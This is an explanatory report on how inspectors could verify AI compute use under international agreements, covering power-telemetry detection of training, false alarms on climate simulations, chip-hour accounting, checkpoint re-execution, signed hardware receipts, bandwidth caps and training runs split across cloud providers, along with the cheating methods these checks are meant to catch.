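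In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid with three AI data centres. They used one-second data to look for periods when the power at all three rose and fell together, as it would if they shared a training job. Their program detected 52% of the 30-second windows in which this happened and wrongly flagged 20.8% of the others. Because most windows did not contain these joint movements, only about 28% of its alarms were correct. The aim was to warn grid operators about sudden joint swings. The study did not test whether the program could recognise training, since AI jobs were also running in the comparison periods.

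### Whether a climate simulation would be flagged

The October paper does not test a climate or weather model. Its 1% false-alarm rate applies only to declared inference, so it can't be used to estimate how often a supercomputing centre would be wrongly accused.

In an appendix, the researchers tested other loads that have a regular cycle, including a non-AI program, an oscillating power controller and inference with requests arriving at fixed intervals. They applied three decision rules that had perfectly separated training from inference. Each rule labelled every one of these loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. The researchers conclude that the meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself.

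The test of the non-AI program is weaker evidence than it may appear, because its power signal was the simulated training signal with more gradual rises and falls. A detector for training was almost bound to react to it. Real scientific programs might produce a very different signal. One can at least compare the timing of the climate model ICON's operations with the frequency range that the tracker searches.

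| Repeated operation | Time per cycle | Cycles per second | Within the tracker's range (0.3–1.7)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated training in the October paper | 0.67–2 seconds | 0.5–1.5 | Yes |
| Swings that Dominion measured | 2.5 seconds | 0.4 | Yes |
| Apertus training step on Alps | 5.7 seconds | 0.18 | No, too slow |
| ICON's basic step on Alps | 0.11 seconds | 9 | No, too fast |
| ICON's radiation update (another run on Alps) | About 4 seconds | 0.25 | No, slightly too slow |
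| ICON's atmosphere–ocean exchange | 6.5 seconds | 0.15 | No, too slow |

Based on timing alone, ICON would not set off the tracker, but Apertus might not either. The tracker might still find Apertus because a sharp, regular drop in power also produces weaker variation at two, three and more times the basic frequency, which for Apertus includes 0.35 and 0.53 cycles per second. The inspector could be more certain of finding it by extending the search to lower frequencies, which the researchers say is possible with longer pieces of the recording, but this would also cover ICON's two slower operations.

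The result would then depend on how much ICON's power use changes during those operations, which none of these studies measured. The changes may be small, because ICON's chips do not need full power, so their power use falls less when they pause. Cheerla adds that power supplies smooth out very quick changes, so a whole facility takes at least about 50 milliseconds to move from one power level to another. That should weaken any signal from a step lasting only 0.11 seconds.

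A slow meter could undo this advantage. If it took two instantaneous readings a second, ICON's nine cycles per second would show up as about 0.8, in the middle of the training range, just as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Taking 20 readings a second avoids the problem, as does filtering out fast changes before taking the readings.

### Measuring one chip's supply

A sensor close to a single chip picks up details that are lost in a building's total electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory, and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered training and inference with 17 language models, plus 25 kinds of non-AI load, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on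 language models that were not in its training data.

Training was recognisable mainly by the memory-bound parameter update at the end of each step, when the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes.

The non-AI loads included Fourier transforms, multiplication of matrices that consist mostly of zeros, and sorting. The transforms and multiplications are limited by memory, as many climate calculations are, so the result is mildly encouraging for climate scientists. But each load repeated one simple operation, whereas a full climate model switches between many and pauses to exchange data. Those pauses could look like the quiet period in training.

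In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a classifier that had learned only what permitted work looks like, in this case inference and idle time, and raised an alarm for anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. The tests used one H200 GPU and 23.4 hours of recordings.

The model in these tests had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The false-alarm rates were also measured on little data. The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but nearly all of that time was idle. It raised none during inference, which lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Permitted work may also look different from day to day. In a separate check, a reference recorded within a few minutes of one session led to alarms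 on 29% of ordinary inference from other days.

An alarm here means the chip is doing something its owner did not declare. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. An undeclared climate simulation would therefore probably set off the alarm, and the inspector would be right to ask about it.

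If a weather centre declared its simulation, the inspector could record it under supervision and later check for the same pattern. This could work even if the simulation looks somewhat like training, because the inspector would be comparing it with its own earlier recording. However, a research centre may run hundreds of different programs and change them often. The study used one small AI model and did not test how many recordings an inspector would need there. It also did not test one probe on several GPUs at once, so a large facility might need very many probes.

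### What has changed since April 2026

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power monitoring alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Ansari also found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms. Papers from later that year partly fill this gap.

| Study | What the sensor measures | Source of the data | False alarms on inference | Non-AI work tested |
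|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power of a whole facility | Simulation | 1% of five-minute recordings | Simulated loads with a training-like cycle |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | Measurements on an H200 | 0.6% of five-second windows | Simple programs, flagged as undeclared |

There are published false-alarm rates for mistaking inference for training, although the figure for a whole facility comes from simulated data. There are none for mistaking climate simulation for training, whether measured at the building's supply or at the chip.

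Ansari's claim about climate simulation is therefore still untested. The October paper makes it more plausible for a meter at the building's supply, because anything with a suitable cycle can trigger the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp give a reason to doubt it for a fast probe on a single chip, because they separated training from 25 simple non-AI loads using the current alone. Earlier studies that Kimpson cites also identified programs on supercomputers from their power use, but the operators were not trying to hide anything.

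Ansari thought power readings could identify AI work in the near term if inspectors combined them with other signals. For a suspected climate simulation, one such signal is storage traffic. The inspector could also ask the scientists to rerun an hour of the simulation from a saved restart file while a meter records the power use. If the new recording looked like the suspicious one, the simulation would be a good explanation for the earlier readings.

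## Accounting for every chip-hour in a data centre

An inspector does not need to recognise training if the operator can show that the chips were busy with other work. Researchers call this compute accounting. The operator declares every job, the inspector checks the declarations, and the chip-hours that remain unexplained limit how much computing the operator could have hidden. If too few remain for a large training run, the operator did not carry one out on those chips.

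Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe the method in detail. They started from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For a data centre, the procedure is roughly:

1. The inspector counts the chips and multiplies by the hours in the period. Electricity meters on the servers can show how many of those hours the chips were active.
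2. The operator logs each job, with its code, its data and the chips it ran on. It also gives the inspector a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the log. The string does not reveal the log, but it would no longer match if the operator later changed an entry.
3. The inspector picks some of the jobs at random and checks that they ran as declared.
4. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed and subtracts them from the total.

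Accounting covers only the chips the inspector knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding the rest by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few factories make the chips, while a developer could spread a training run over many small sites.

### How small the gap has to be

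Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s that run at 40% utilisation for 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

If the operator can account for 90% of the chip-hours, the unexplained 10% could be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, every month. A smaller gap only makes a hidden run take longer, because the developer can continue it from one month to the next.

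| Unexplained share of chip-hours | Possible hidden computing in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month |
| 3% | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 months |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | 8 years |

Gaps in the accounting also add up across sites. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and a tenth of them could do ten training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

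An honest operator may struggle to get the gap below 10%. The inspector can calculate how much computing a declared job needed, but has to convert this to chip-hours by assuming a utilisation. If the inspector accepts whatever the operator claims, the operator can say that an efficient job ran slowly and use the spare hours for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the job ran efficiently. For the language model Apertus, at 40% utilisation, this gives:

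6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 0.4) ≈ 4.7 million chip-hours

The training run actually took about 6 million chip-hours, because the chips reached only 31% utilisation. More than a fifth of those chip-hours would look undeclared to the inspector, although all of them went to Apertus. The inspector could assume a lower utilisation, but a more efficient developer would then need fewer chip-hours than the inspector allowed and could use the rest for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

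An inspector who estimates computing from power use has a similar problem. If a chip repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, a quarter of its work would seem unaccounted for, because the usual formula leaves out the repeat. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Repeating part of a job

An inspector can use a training run's checkpoints to test a declaration. The inspector picks a checkpoint at random, loads it on a machine that both sides trust, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint and compares the result with the original.

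The checkpoints of Apertus divide its training run into about 3,600 segments of roughly 1,600 chip-hours each. If a tenth of the segments were false, an inspector who repeated 44 of them would have a 1% chance (0.9⁴⁴) of missing all the false ones. The check would take about 72,000 chip-hours, 1.2% of the original run.

But a cheat might need to falsify very little. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator joins records from two runs, so only the segment at the join is false. The 44 repetitions would find that segment about once in 80 attempts. Checking every segment with a test that needs little computing, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters, would work better.

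The operator could also submit code that appears to train the model but copies finished parameters hidden in the data. Inspectors could check that the code has the structure of real training, and require a random starting point and a random order of data. Researchers have done few experiments on these defences, and a random order is impossible in reinforcement learning that generates its data during the run.

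Computing that an operator declares as inference needs a separate check, because the operator could report training as inference. The inspector can rerun a random sample of customers' questions if the operator has stored them, along with the exact model and settings.

Rerunning an honestly reported computation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can change. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs often run faster when they don't fix the order. Baker and colleagues think inference can be made exactly repeatable with little overhead, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they would either control the variation or measure its normal size and accept differences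 up to that size.

The trusted machine is the hardest part to obtain. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The operator's model, data and code would go into it, but the inspector would receive only the result of the test. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies the chips and the operator controls everything that leaves the room, including radio signals. The software for repeating a job largely exists, but Harack and colleagues list a roadmap to a neutral data centre among the research still to be done.

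### Signed records from the chip

If the chips kept reliable records, an inspector would have less need to repeat jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor. The second processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and it signs "receipts" for the work with a secret key. If someone opens the case, the device erases the key.

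Each intermediate result comes with a receipt. If three chips contributed to a result, their processors can add the three amounts of computing and issue a new receipt for the total. The system can follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from, and so count all the computing that went into a finished model. The last receipt might show only that the total was below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the inspector would not learn the exact figure or see the model.

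To stop an operator from deleting receipts, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip store a count of the receipts it has issued. The inspector could also compare the total computing recorded on the receipts with the data centre's capacity. Some problems remain. For example, the operator could label results calculated elsewhere as training data, which would leave the computing used to produce them out of the total. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable.

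Confidential computing, which some current Nvidia chips support, is a partial version of this technology. In April 2025 it did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would change this. It may also be too easy to break. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

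### Limits on links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that requires no access to the operator's code. The operator divides its chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips within a group have fast connections, but each group has only a slow link to the outside. The link is fast enough for the text of questions and answers but too slow for the gradients exchanged during training.

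Suppose the limit is 100 megabits per second. A group that generates 100,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs only 3% of that. But if several groups trained a 70-billion-parameter model together, each exchange of 140 gigabytes of gradients would take about three hours, whereas an Apertus training step took 5.7 seconds. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP.

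Better training methods could weaken this restriction. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold on models with up to 1 billion parameters. If that worked for a model the size of Apertus, the slow link would slow training by a factor of about four instead of 2,000. Even with the slow link, the groups could also write answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, because the answers are only text.

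According to Scher and Thiergart, operators could probably set up such limits with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and keep watching them. The inspectors would learn how the operator arranges its chips but nothing about its models or customers.

The limit would also make large climate simulations impractical. By a rough estimate, a group of 128 chips in the ICON run on Alps would have to send about 80 megabytes to its neighbours in each 0.11-second step. At 100 megabits per second, this would take more than six seconds, so the simulation would run over 50 times slower.

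### How a climate centre could clear itself

Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or use a neural network to do it so that the inspector could check it like any other AI job. Neither option would suit a centre that bought GPUs to run detailed climate simulations. But climate models are seldom secret, so the centre could let the inspector read its code and rerun part of the simulation.

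The inspector runs the declared code from a restart file and compares the result with what the centre recorded. The rerun also shows how long the work takes, so the centre could not claim six hours for a simulation that takes one hour.

The two simulations are unlikely to agree exactly for long. Using a different number of chips can change the order of additions, especially in sums that cover the whole globe, and this can change the last digit of the result. The atmosphere is chaotic, so that small difference grows until the two simulations have different weather. One hour of the ICON run on Alps covered almost four simulated days and about 33,000 steps. It would be easier to compare the first few hundred steps, while the differences are still tiny. The centre would then have to frequently log some values, such as the temperature at a thousand fixed points.

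The trusted machine would also need at least 2,048 chips to run the 1.25-kilometre version of ICON. The small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues imagine might be able to repeat only coarser simulations.

Receipts would avoid the repetition. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, an operator that uses many AI chips for simulations unrelated to AI could combine all its job receipts for a month into one that covers all the chips. However, "no AI" is hard to define for a climate model that contains a small neural network. A claim about quantity would be easier to check. A 30-year ICON simulation on Alps would do only around 10²³ FLOP, so a reliable count of operations would rule out a training run at the EU's threshold without anyone identifying the job.

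This works only if the chips provide a trustworthy count of the operations they actually perform. Without one, a climate centre has to account for its computing in chip-hours, because simulations run at such a small fraction of the chips' top speed.

The plausibility of the declaration matters too. Baker and colleagues note that it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The same claim from a national weather service would be much less surprising, though the service probably couldn't afford that much computing.

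### One run in several places

A provider's total for each customer can miss a training run that is split across several providers. Suppose providers must report any customer who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four of them. Each provider sees 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reports nothing. The same can happen within one provider if the developer uses several accounts and the provider adds up usage by account instead of by customer. The pieces can run one after another, each continuing from the previous checkpoint, or at the same time with regular exchanges of data.

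Seferis and Fist compare this with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit, and argue that pooled records would reveal it. Their proposal rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
- Providers can record each job's computing, duration and network traffic without reading its content.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share records of large jobs with one another or with a central body.
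- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more would be out of date.

The central body would collect records of each customer's large jobs from all providers. It would add together jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If their combined computing or speed passed a limit, an inspector would investigate. To include the pieces of a divided run, Seferis and Fist would set the minimum job size at about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the former US executive order.

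They also argue that disguising a training job can add activity to it but cannot reduce the computing, speed and network capacity that training needs. This argument is convincing for a single large run on a fast network, but less so for a run split into loosely connected pieces. They acknowledge that their method fails if the pieces need almost no communication.

Seferis and Fist have not tested the method on real records, and their assumptions fit the largest runs best. Far more than ten providers could supply the chips for a run at the EU's threshold, and developers that own their chips would not appear in cloud records. Customer checks would also have to identify who owns each company, or the central body would treat a developer using several companies as several customers.

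False alarms would be common. Seferis and Fist's rule labels a job as training if its theoretical computing, speed and network capacity are all high, and a 30-year ICON climate simulation on the Alps supercomputer would probably meet all three conditions. They accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few customers to be large enough to trigger them. But they also warn that training could be disguised as weather or climate forecasting, so the climate centre would still have to prove what it ran.

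Receipts that travel with the model would handle a divided training run more directly. Each new piece would carry forward the total computing used in earlier pieces, whichever provider hosted them.

### What works now

The three reports on international verification agree that nobody could fully carry out this kind of accounting today.

| | What could start now | What someone still has to build | Expected time |
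|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work | Sensors, secure chips and trusted clusters, with tests against cheating | No date |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Trusted data centres and tamper-proof monitoring | Years for most methods; under two for one FlexHEG design |
| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing on some chips, once inspectors have checked it | Monitoring devices for networks and a neutral data centre | Within five years of serious effort |

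This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the authors overlap. Scher also helped write the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who worked on the RAND paper, and Onni Aarne, who worked on FlexHEG.

These researchers disagree most about how far existing security features can be trusted. Harack and colleagues think monitoring could start quickly with confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a government that controls the building they are in, and Scher and Thiergart share this doubt. For a treaty between rivals, the record of broken security features supports the sceptics. A national regulator that checks companies might accept weaker protection, because it can also search offices and fine people who lie.

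Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chip would take years to reach enough data centres. But Baker and colleagues calculate that recording all the traffic on a connection of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so an outside device would have to sample the traffic.

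The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work still describes secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure as targets for research. Until they exist, an inspector would depend heavily on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors, and staff like these could notice a false declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could use a small, closely watched team instead.

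### Secrecy, cost and abuse

A log detailed enough to repeat a data centre's jobs would contain much of what its owner most wants to protect, including the model, the training data and perhaps customers' private questions. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their questions at all. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own records, or saving only a random sample. Privacy is a much bigger obstacle than storage, which they estimate would add 0.01% or less to the cost of inference.

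The monitoring equipment could be used for spying. The RAND paper proposes simple, public designs that both sides can inspect, with readings that stay on site until an inspector examines them under supervision. Military data centres would be especially difficult to monitor, because even a record of when the chips were busy might be sensitive.

Precise accounting might require millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but leave more room for error. Replacing insecure chips could cost far more. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

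Governments could also misuse a system that reports on chips or switches them off. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any rules that the chips enforce. They argue that chips that only send reports would give states no coercive power they do not already have. But they acknowledge that a government could compel a user to send reports, and cheap, reliable reports would make such surveillance easier. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exclude most researchers and companies but still include a large climate centre.
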